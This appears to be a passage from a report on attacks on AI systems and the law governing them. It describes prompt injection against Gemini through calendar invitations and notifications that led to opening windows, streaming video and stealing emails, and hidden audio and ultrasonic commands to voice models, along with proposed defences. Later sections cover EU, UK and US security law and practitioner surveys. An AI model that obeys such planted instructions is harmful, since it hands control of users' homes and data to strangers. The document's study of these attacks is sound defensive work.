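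The model also cannot ignore every instruction in outside text, because users often want it to act on them. A user might reasonably ask it to "do what Anna asks in her email." Whether the assistant should follow a particular line in that email depends on what the user meant and whether Anna really wrote it, and the model may not be able to tell either from the text alone.

### The calendar invitation study

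Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini's web and phone apps and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini, using only their own accounts. The attacker sent an invitation, an email or a shared document with an instruction in its title. The attack began when the user asked the assistant about appointments, messages or files.

Gemini already had some protection. An agent could not start another agent or see its work, so the calendar agent could not directly operate the windows. But the calendar agent passed its output to the orchestrator, which could use every tool. In many of the attacks, the orchestrator acted only after the user's next reply, when the question about appointments seemed finished.

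For each of the study's 14 scenarios, the table gives the researchers' risk rating and their estimate of the risk if Google added a set of protections they proposed.

| Scenarios | Risk | Estimated risk with protections |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting titles, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, turning on a boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
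| Spam, deleting or adding appointments, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation through the assistant's long-term memory | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, are rated high or above. The paper gives 73%, which would be correct if it counted video streaming twice, once for invitations and once for emails.

The paper says its authors demonstrated all 14 scenarios, but for the disinformation scenario they relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration. They describe the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

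Each rating combines the harm an attack could do with its likelihood. For likelihood, the researchers gave scores from 0 to 3 for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the user has to do. A higher score means an easier attack. For most scenarios the average was

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and they class anything from 2.4 up as "very likely". This measures how easy an attack would be to attempt. It doesn't show how often one would succeed, and the paper reports no success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which classifies the video attack as spyware, notes that a question about the calendar is not guaranteed to set it off.

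A user may also be able to stop an attack by keeping invitations from unknown senders off the calendar, though Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. Changing it would not stop a colleague or former partner whom the calendar already recognises. The attacks that opened other apps, including the video call attack, worked only on Android phones.

### Google's fixes and the later attacks

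Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and published them that August. In between, Google added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter checks on links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. In a statement printed in the paper, Google says it reran the original attacks with many variations and confirmed that the defences worked, but it gives no figures.

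Google also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its own product. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) more accurately calls them practical.

Two later tests give a better idea of how well the fixes worked. One of the three researchers, Or Yair, tested Gemini again for his employer, the security company SafeBreach. Its *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) reports that the original method, which delayed an action until the user replied, now failed every time. Yair then found a way in through notifications from messaging apps and again achieved nearly all the earlier outcomes. He could also change the assistant's long-term memory and set up recurring tasks, which he had not managed before. SafeBreach reported the attacks to Google on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved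 classifier had stopped them.

Yair had helped write the first study, so this retest was not independent. The security company Miggo did an independent test with a different invitation attack, which SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported on 19 January. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains that Gemini summarised the victim's private meetings, copied the summary into a new appointment that the attacker could see, and gave the victim a harmless answer. Miggo's head of research said the method worked despite the changes Google made after the first study, according to Android Authority. Google has since fixed this problem too.

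Google's fixes therefore seem to have stopped the attacks that prompted them, but not new versions of those attacks. Outsiders can only partly check the latest fixes, because Google has not published the tests behind them.

All these tests were on Gemini, so they do not show how well Amazon protects Alexa+ or Apple protects Siri. Alexa+ also relies on language models, which is a reason to test it the same way. Nassi and colleagues are concerned about Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, because it summarises incoming notifications automatically. An attack through such a summary might work without the user asking for anything, but the researchers did not try one.

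SafeBreach warns that an instruction planted through a phone could later affect a household speaker that runs Gemini, because Gemini's long-term memory is tied to the user's account. SafeBreach ran its demonstrations on a phone.

### Instructions hidden in recordings

Some newer models process sound directly instead of first turning it into text. A user might ask one to summarise a meeting or name a song, and an attacker could alter the recording beforehand. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out this attack with adversarial examples.

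The attacker does not know what the user will ask about the recording, so the altered version has to work with many requests. If x is the original recording, x̃ the altered one and r the response the attacker wants, the attack looks for

min over x̃ close to x of: average over requests u of L(f(x̃, u), r)

A recording prepared for only one request usually failed with others, so the researchers prepared each recording with 100 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. They also trained the recording to draw more of the model's attention, the internal weighting that sets how much each part of the input affects the output.

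The researchers tried to make 13 openly available models refuse requests, give false information, show phishing links or use tools without permission, among other things. The attacks succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the goal. They worked much less often on SpeechGPT, an older model, where success rates were 15% to 42%. They also worked less often when the altered part was a small share of a long recording. On one small model, altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip worked 58% of the time, and altering 30 seconds worked 89%.

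The attack needs white-box access, but companies often publish models closely related to the ones they sell. The researchers used published models to prepare recordings, then sent the recordings to three commercial services.

| Service | Success across six goals | Success at misusing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal, Microsoft Azure | 53–98% | 58% |
| Voxtral Mini, Mistral AI | 52–97% | 65% |
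| Voxtral Small, Mistral AI | 14–65% | 41% |

These rates probably overstate how often a typical attempt would succeed, because the researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on the published model, but an attacker could select recordings the same way. The third service is the hardest test, since its language model differs from the one used to prepare the recordings. The researchers sent the audio to all three services as files, so the results don't show whether the attack would work when played through a loudspeaker.

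Chen and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but they relied on measures of sound quality and did not ask anyone to listen. For each type of audio, the signal-to-noise ratio averaged at least 28.6 decibels, a level at which the recording is about 700 times as powerful as the change. However, the changes resemble the natural echo of a room, and the researchers compared each altered recording with a version that already had an echo, so the measures leave out the echo itself. A listener might notice the echo but would have little reason to think it contained an instruction.

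### A second voice over the user's

An attacker in the same room could instead play an instruction while the user is speaking. Liu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), using 11 models and 200 pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair from the user and one from the attacker. They tried ten ways of hiding the attacker's voice, including ultrasound, distortion that sounds like background noise, and speech in a foreign language. The models had access to simulated tools, so the researchers could record what each model tried to do.

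On average, the models followed the attacker's instructions 49% of the time. Ultrasound was the most successful method at 82%, compared with 72% for foreign speech and 6% for whispering. Most of these results came from digitally mixed audio, so they leave out some of the difficulties of reaching a real microphone.

A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 69%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least vulnerable, at 27%, but it also carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite may have ignored many attacks because it did not understand them. Improving an assistant's understanding of audio could therefore make it both more useful and easier to attack.

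People could hear some of these instructions without recognising them as a threat. For example, a sentence in a language the user doesn't speak would attract little attention in a café. When Liu, Li and colleagues tested their attacks on volunteers, some found the instructions hard to notice or understand. The researchers also report successful attacks on the Doubao AI Smartphone, which is already on sale.

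### Asking the user before acting

A confirmation request can stop an attack even when the model follows the hidden instruction. Google uses these requests for risky actions, and SafeBreach's failed attempts with the old method suggest that Google's changes had some effect. SafeBreach does not say how many attempts it made, and Google changed several things at once, so the effect of confirmation alone is unknown.

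Chen and colleagues' results give a rough measure of how much asking the user for confirmation helps. In their hardest tool test, the hidden instruction told the model to read the user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker. The attack worked 59% of the time on Voxtral Mini, which often asked the user before sending the email, and 83% and 95% of the time on the two other models. The models differ in other ways too, so confirmation may not explain the whole gap. The software around Voxtral Mini did not require confirmation, and a rule that blocked every unconfirmed email should do better.

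Confirmation fails if the user does not know what they are agreeing to. SafeBreach's later attack exploited this. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) reports that the user heard something different from what the security check received. The assistant should not write or speak the confirmation request itself, because an attacker who controls its output may be able to change the question. Ordinary software could instead show the exact action on the phone's screen and wait for the owner to unlock the phone. This would be slower than saying "yes", and people who had to approve every light switch would soon stop reading the requests, so it makes more sense to save confirmation for actions such as opening a window, starting a video call or sending private data.

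### Limiting what each source can trigger

An assistant could also restrict its actions after it reads outside text. Nassi and colleagues propose that once the assistant opens an invitation, it should need the user's approval to start another agent or change its long-term memory. They would also limit how many tools it can use per request.

They also propose running each request twice, once with the outside text and once without it, and checking with the user when the outcomes differ. The outcomes would clearly differ if an invitation made the assistant open a window. But they would also differ if the user asked for directions to an address in an email, because the assistant cannot find the address without reading the email, so the method would interrupt many legitimate requests.

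The estimated reduction in risk from these proposals is not a measurement. Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker would need expert knowledge, a cluster of powerful processors, details of the defences and several months of preparation. Their new likelihood score was

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

which is just below the cut-off of 1.2 for "unlikely". If an attacker needed only a few weeks to prepare, the score would rise to 1.33. The risk of someone opening the windows would then be high, not medium.

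Yair's second attack suggests that the assumptions were too favourable. He used trial and error to work out how Google's new check probably worked, and reported a way around it less than eight weeks after Google's statement on the first study. His success does not disprove the estimate, because Google had not adopted exactly the protections it assumed, but it does show that a skilled attacker may not need inside information or months of work.

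Users can set some limits themselves by disconnecting services they don't need. An assistant with no access to the windows cannot open them, even if an invitation contains instructions to do so. This is the most dependable protection, but it removes the features that people bought the assistant for.

### Filters and screening models

A filter is meant to detect a hidden instruction before the assistant acts on it. Miggo's attack shows the main difficulty, because its text looked like a request a user might reasonably make and was harmful only because it came from someone else. A filter that looks for suspicious words could not detect that difference.

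In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present a model that screens speech by classifying the audio directly instead of waiting for a transcript. In a test on 947 clips, it missed 7 of the 300 harmful ones (2.33%) and wrongly flagged 1 of the 647 safe ones (0.15%). Another table in the paper gives a miss rate of 2.0% at the same setting. At a false alarm rate of 0.15%, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have one rejected about once a month.

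These results are promising for harmful speech that sounds harmful, such as a request for someone's password. But the developers tested their own model, and they used English speech that actors recorded in studios. Four of the seven clips it missed had background noise, which most homes have. The developers did not test the model on the altered recordings from Chen's team, and a stranger's calm request to open the garage door would contain nothing obviously harmful for it to detect.

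Liu, Li and colleagues instead compared voices. Their software separates overlapping voices and blocks the request if a second person seems to be giving an instruction. This cut the average success rate of their attacks from 49% to about 14%. False alarms depended heavily on the background noise. Out of 200 harmless requests, the software blocked none with station noise, 28 with cafeteria noise and 70 with meeting noise. The researchers acknowledge that it may also fail if the attacker clones the user's voice.

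Chen and colleagues tested several defences against altered recordings on Voxtral Mini. Adding a warning with examples to the model's instructions made little difference to most attacks. Asking the model to check its own response caught only 28% of attacks. A detector that measured the model's attention did much better, finding 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers designed an attack to avoid this detector, detection fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

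### Separating planning from reading

A more radical design would use two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a list of steps. The second, which has no access to tools, reads the emails and invitations and returns specific items such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then carries out the steps. If the plan is only to look up appointments and read them out, no text in an invitation can add a step that opens a window.

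Gemini's structure in the 2025 study looked similar but lacked the essential restriction. Its orchestrator made the plan, then read the agents' findings and could change the plan in response.

The two-model design would not stop some attacks. A malicious invitation could still make the reading model return a false address or an abusive message, which the assistant would then use or read out. The design also would not protect against an attacker's voice layered over the user's, because the planning model would receive the attacker's words as part of the request. It could help against an altered recording of a meeting, because the assistant could send the file to the reading model. The design would work poorly for requests such as "deal with my email", because the assistant cannot make a useful plan until it knows what the messages contain.

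None of these studies measured this design on a home assistant, so the case for it is based on how it works. A fair test would have to count both the attacks it stopped and the ordinary requests the assistant could no longer carry out.

### Whether layered protection is enough

Google says that several layers of protection, updated as new attacks appear, keep its assistants secure. In its reply to the first study, it says that the changes "substantially hardened" them. With three layers that each miss one attempt in ten, only one attempt in a thousand would get through, provided the layers' misses are unrelated.

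In practice the mistakes are probably related. Text that reads like a normal user request may pass the filter and also make the action look justified at the next check. An attacker can also send many invitations with little effort, and one success may be enough.

SafeBreach argues that existing protections are inadequate as long as a single model receives both trusted and untrusted instructions, because an attacker only has to seem legitimate. But Nassi and colleagues think a good combination of protections could lower the risk to medium or below. They also argue that the industry underestimates the danger, partly because few such attacks have occurred outside research. None of these studies documents a criminal using a hidden instruction to take over someone's home assistant.

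The record so far supports SafeBreach on the most serious actions. Researchers got past Google's protections twice after the first round of fixes, each time gaining access to private data or control of devices. Layered protections may be enough for an assistant that only reads out appointments, since a mistake usually does limited harm. For windows, cameras and private messages, the assistant needs a check that cannot be influenced by text in the conversation.

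## Security duties in law for credit models and home assistants

Article 15 of the European Union (EU) AI Act of 2024 names attacks on machine-learning models and requires companies to protect against them. It covers credit scoring and most diagnostic software, but in July 2026 the EU postponed its application to December 2027 for credit scoring and August 2028 for medical devices. Most home assistants fall outside Article 15 and come under a separate EU law on connected products.

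### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, the system must have protection against:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components used in training;
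- adversarial examples, or "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake";
- confidentiality attacks, which would include membership inference;
- flaws in the model.

Prompt injection is not on the list, but it should still come under the article's general duty to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. A stranger who hides a command in a document fits that description. A loan applicant who overstates their income fits it less well, because the lender invited the application. The article does not make clear whether the false income is ordinary fraud, as a lender could argue, or an input designed to cause a mistake, as a regulator could reply.

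The article also sets no threshold for acceptable performance, so a provider cannot tell from it whether a performance drop like those in the Lending Club tests would be acceptable. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find that these provisions have shortcomings and that their legal terms differ from those used in machine-learning research. The law leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

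The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must keep a technical file with signed and dated test reports and a description of its security measures. Its instructions must tell the buyer the level of robustness and cybersecurity it has tested. A European hospital should therefore learn more about a product's security than a US hospital does, since US makers send such details mainly to the FDA. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, recommends keeping reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. Such tests would satisfy the law's provision on errors and faults, but a provider would also need to test against someone trying to cause an error.

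### Which lending systems count as high-risk

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness or sets their credit score. Lawmakers included it to protect applicants rather than to prevent losses to lenders, because a low score can shut someone out of credit, housing or a phone contract, and a model can repeat past discrimination.

The credit entry in Annex III does not classify AI for detecting financial fraud as high-risk, and the annex also leaves out software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be. Fraudulent applicants to the Paycheck Protection Program got forged tax forms and invented farms past these kinds of checks. Article 15 will require a European lender to protect its credit model, but not the software that checks whether an applicant exists. The credit entry also covers only people, so it excludes models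 that score companies.

Lenders do have other security duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and many other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage risks to their computer systems, report serious incidents and test their defences. A bank could include its credit model in those tests, but the law does not specifically mention adversarial examples or poisoning.

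### How medical devices come in

Medical AI becomes high-risk by a different route. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under an EU safety law listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. EU medical device law is on that list, and it requires most software that informs a diagnosis to be approved by a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

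The notified body will have to consider Article 15 as part of that approval, whereas a credit-scoring provider can assess itself. The formal check on medical devices will therefore be stronger, although a notified body that knows medical software well may have little experience of attacking models.

The European Commission could weaken the duty before it applies. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the Commission limit individual requirements, including Article 15, where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Device law requires protection against unauthorised access but does not name adversarial examples, so it would be hard to call its protection against them equal.

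The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify device law and move medical devices to a part of Annex I where Article 15 does not apply directly. The July 2026 law made that move for machinery but not for medical devices.

### The new dates and the older systems they spare

The National Law Review confirms that credit assessment is in the December 2027 group and that medical devices are in the group for AI inside regulated products.

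| System | Original date | Current date | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| AI in medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | A notified body |

A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply to it does not have to comply unless its design later changes significantly. Under the amending law, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model can keep selling others of the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A company that launches diagnostic software in July 2028 could therefore sell it for years without complying with Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may cover some products for public hospitals.

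The amending law does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. A lender might retrain its credit model every few months with the same inputs and the same type of network. If that leaves the design unchanged, the exemption could last indefinitely, even though retraining can greatly alter how a model responds to an attack.

### The argument over delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause. Their main practical argument was that nobody could prepare properly without the technical standards, which the Commission had requested from Europe's standards bodies in 2023. Authorities presume that a provider following a finished standard has met the requirements it covers. Without a standard, each company must guess what level of robustness a regulator will consider appropriate.

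EU lawmakers largely accepted this. The amending law cites the late standards, delays in setting up national authorities and the rising cost of compliance as reasons for the new dates. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that even the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft that month. The dates are now fixed, so the high-risk duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

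Critics reply that the delay leaves people exposed while companies keep selling high-risk systems. Digital rights groups opposed the wider package of amendments as a retreat from existing protections. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities said they were concerned about the postponement and urged lawmakers to keep it as short as possible.

The companies' argument is reasonable for small firms. A firm with one diagnostic product cannot easily afford to test for evasion one way in 2026 and another way in 2028. But researchers had published working attacks on credit and medical models years before the deadline, and a provider could have tested against those without waiting for a standard. The exemption for older systems also makes the postponement more harmful than it looks, because any system launched in the extra 12 or 16 months may escape the duty for as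 long as its design stays the same.

### Home assistants and the Cyber Resilience Act

The July 2026 amendments make it clearer that an ordinary home assistant is not high-risk. AI used only for convenience or user assistance does not count as a safety component. A product also does not become high-risk just because its radio needs an outside assessment, which might otherwise have made smart speakers high-risk. AI whose failure would endanger health or safety still counts as a safety component, so an assistant that controls a boiler could be harder to classify than one that plays music.

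The main security law for these products is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, which covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It puts general-purpose smart home assistants in the lower of two classes of "important" products, along with smart locks, alarms and security cameras. The maker can assess its own product if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment.

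From 11 December 2027, makers must assess security risks, sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and keep a list of software components. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. These duties also cover online services that the maker is responsible for and the device needs to work. That should include the language model behind an assistant, at least where the same company makes both.

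Unlike Article 15, the Act does not list attacks on models, so whether it covers them depends largely on the word "exploitable". A weakness is exploitable if an attacker could use it under practical conditions. A maker could argue that hiding a transmitter under someone's table is not practical, but it would have more trouble arguing this about hidden instructions in calendar invitations, which require only an email address.

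One duty, in force since 11 September 2026, requires makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, including those affecting older products. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and fuller details within 72 hours. The duty depends on reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the vulnerability, so researchers who attack their own accounts, as Nassi's team did, would not trigger it.

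The reports could eventually show how often criminals attack home assistants, which nobody outside the companies now knows. However, they go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. A maker also has to notice an attack before it can report it, which is hard when the commands are inaudible.

Apart from its reporting duties, the Act covers products already on the market in December 2027 only if their makers substantially modify them after that. An update that lets an old speaker read email and open doors might count as a substantial modification. Meanwhile, EU radio equipment rules have required internet-connected wireless devices to protect networks and personal data since August 2025.

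Under the amending law, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, if its maker's declaration covers the protection that Article 15 requires. This could help a company that sells credit-scoring software. It will not help most of the systems discussed here, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and home assistants are rarely high-risk.

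### Connected products in the UK and the US

The United Kingdom's rules took effect earlier and require less. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on connected consumer products. Makers must also tell the public how to report a security problem and how long they will provide updates. They can set a short update period as long as they publish it.

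These rules address the way criminals have taken over large numbers of cheap cameras and routers, which is by trying factory passwords. The rules do little about attacks on voice assistants. A smart speaker with no default password and a long update period can still carry out a stranger's ultrasonic command or a hidden instruction.

The US has no general federal security law for smart speakers. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment, approved a voluntary label called the US Cyber Trust Mark. A maker whose product passed tests at an approved laboratory could put the mark on the box, with a code linking to details such as how long the product will receive updates. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to run the scheme, withdrew in December 2025, before buyers could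 look for the mark in shops.

The label could help buyers who cannot judge a product's security themselves. Its value would depend on the tests, and its criteria came from general guidance on connected devices rather than research on attacks through sound or hidden text.

### Model-risk guidance for US banks

US lenders face no equivalent of Article 15. Their supervisors have instead issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the first joint version in April 2011.

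According to a comparison by the consultancy Protiviti (2026), the 2011 guidance advised banks to validate a model in three main ways, by checking that its design makes sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The guidance recommended testing a model over a range of inputs, including extreme ones, but did not call for tests against someone trying to deceive it.

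The supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 version had no such threshold, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026).

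The new guidance does not mention tests against deliberate manipulation either. Its examples include testing a model on data it was not trained on and on data from a later period, comparing different assumptions and checking data quality. Some of these could reveal manipulation indirectly. If borrowers learn to game a score, a test on later loans may show that its predictions have worsened. But the lender will already have paid out the money, and the test would not show whether gaming, a recession or a change in customers was the cause.

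A bank could still include adversarial tests, and the guidance encourages critical review by independent experts. But the guidance is non-enforceable by its own terms, and the supervisors have promised not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poorly managed model risk. The guidance also covers models that banks buy from other companies, so it would apply to a platform such as Upstart mainly through its partner banks, many of which may be too small for the guidance to have much effect.

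The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the supervisors think they are changing too quickly. On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners that covers uses including credit decisions. The framework uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence".

The OCC's framework covers prompt injection and other attempts to manipulate an agent's instructions, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The framework creates no new requirements, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), expects examiners to look more closely at real-time credit decisions and says higher-risk uses may warrant more rigorous testing. Ordinary credit models remain under the April guidance, so examiners have a written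 cue to ask about hidden instructions to a lending agent but not about adversarial changes to a loan application.

Supervisors defend general principles by arguing that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to deal with the risks in the meantime. He is right that a bank can run tests without a rule requiring them. But lenders have less reason to look for poisoning attacks that cause wrongful refusals than for manipulated applications, because the refused borrowers would bear the harm, whereas a lender bears much of the loss from manipulated applications itself.

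### Deployment and duty compared

The table compares the spread of these systems with the dates of the main security duties. Most of the deployment figures are American, so they show how early companies began using such systems, but not how many people in Europe use them.

| Sector | Deployment | General security duties | Duty that names attacks on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Automated approval of US pandemic loans in 2020; 91% of Upstart's loans automated by 2026 | EU financial firms from January 2025 | EU credit scoring from December 2027 |
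| Medical imaging | US authorisations of AI devices, most of them in radiology, rose from 6 in 2015 to 335 in 2025 | EU device law from May 2021; US section 524B from March 2023 | EU from August 2028 |
| Home assistants | Amazon's first Echo in 2014; assistants built on language models from 2025 | UK from April 2024; EU radio rules from August 2025; Cyber Resilience Act in full from December 2027 | None for ordinary assistants |

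Medical devices have had general duties the longest of the three but will be the last to come under Article 15. The first general duties in the table for home assistants came about ten years after the first Echo.

### Enforcement so far

No authority can yet fine a company for breaking Article 15. Once the duty applies, the maximum fine will be the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, it will be the lower of the two, so a device maker with a turnover of €5 million would face at most €150,000. This protects small firms from ruin, but an adversarial testing programme could cost some of them more than the fine.

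The Cyber Resilience Act's design duties are not enforceable yet either, and its reporting duty is only a few months old. Since April 2024, the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards has been able to fine companies up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. No fine against the maker of a major voice assistant is widely known. This could mean the makers comply, since the three requirements are easy for a large company to meet.

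US bank supervisors have mostly been asking banks about their AI. Examiners want to know how banks use it in lending and identity checks and whether they can shut it down, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, which relies on unnamed sources. By October they were also asking what limits banks place on AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Neither article mentions a penalty over a manipulated credit model.

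Penalties may become less likely. Recent policies make it harder for examiners to formally criticize a bank, and the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the supervisors to withdraw the policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, is considering changes to its examinations of banks' technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency wants examiners to focus on significant risks without discouraging banks from experimenting.

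## What organisations say they do to protect their models

Regulators rarely check whether a company has protected its models from attack, so outsiders mostly depend on what employees tell researchers. Those answers reflect what employees believe and are willing to admit, and the main surveys did not include tests of any models.

### Interviews at 28 organisations

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* on interviews with 28 organisations that already used machine learning seriously. The researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed a developer who built models and the person in charge of security at each organisation. In some organisations, one person held both roles.

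Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 (88%) said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently because it includes the three government bodies that gave no usable answer. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about malware and targeted phishing emails.

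Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted attack. One organisation that used models through a cloud service expected the provider to supply robust ones. The vendors of hospital image archives, however, blamed their customers' settings. If each side expects the other to act, weaknesses may go unfixed.

The researchers also asked which single attack would do the most damage. Ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples. The researchers suggest that poisoning stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and began posting racist messages.

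The sample included five healthcare organisations and two banks, too few to show much about either sector. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity and would probably be better prepared than most. However, Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits when other organisations seem to lack protection. Surveys by other security vendors and by consultancies deserve caution for the same reason.

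### What 139 practitioners had seen

In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but few of them described an attack on a model.

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security incident, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
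| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

The five attacks make up 3.6% of the sample. Two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous routes, and in both cases the respondent doubted that anyone had caused the error on purpose. In another, job seekers sent spam to a recruitment system to find out what worked. The last two were poisoning attacks. One respondent gave few details, and the other described training data labellers who felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work.

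Even if this sample were random, five cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 1.5% to 8%. But the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online groups, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, which may have attracted people interested in security. As many as 35 respondents may have been academics with no industry experience, which would lower the count.

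Eighteen respondents (12.9%) worked in healthcare and seven (5%) in finance and insurance. The researchers found no link between working in healthcare and having encountered an incident, but 18 people are too few to rule out a link.

The questionnaire also included an invented attack, in which training data would somehow delete the model. Some respondents rated it as highly relevant, although on average they took the real attacks more seriously. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how well respondents understood the threats.

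### Who had more protections

Grosse and colleagues counted how many of seven kinds of protection each organisation had, including documentation, fail-safe plans and procedures for responding to incidents. Organisations had more protections if they had used AI in production for longer, had already experienced an incident, or expected to become a target. Respondents who said they knew about attacks on models also reported more protections. Organisation size made no clear difference.

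The link with past incidents may exist because organisations add protections after an attack, or because those with better monitoring notice attacks that others miss. A survey at a single point in time cannot separate the two explanations. The count also measures general good practice, such as having a fail-safe plan and an incident procedure, which a company could have without ever having tested its model on an altered input.

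### Who can reach the data and the model

Most attacks are possible only if an outsider can reach some part of the system. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could reach. The rows in the table add up to less than 100%, partly because some people skipped questions.

| Part of the system | Outsiders have access | Outsiders have no access |
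|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both the model and a way to send it inputs, which together allow white-box evasion. About 35% gave outsiders the access needed for black-box evasion.

A black-box attacker also needs enough queries. The researchers compared respondents' answers with 11 published black-box attacks, eight of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries, and over half of those set no limit. The researchers concluded that academics often assume an attacker has more access than is common in practice. They also found that all six types of attack they studied were possible against some of the systems.

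The gap was similar for poisoning. In 13 of the 16 academic papers reviewed, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, which few outsiders could do directly. However, 48.1% of respondents used their own data to adjust a model that someone else had trained. An attacker could poison that earlier model without touching the company's data. Medical imaging developers often start from a ready-made network in this way.

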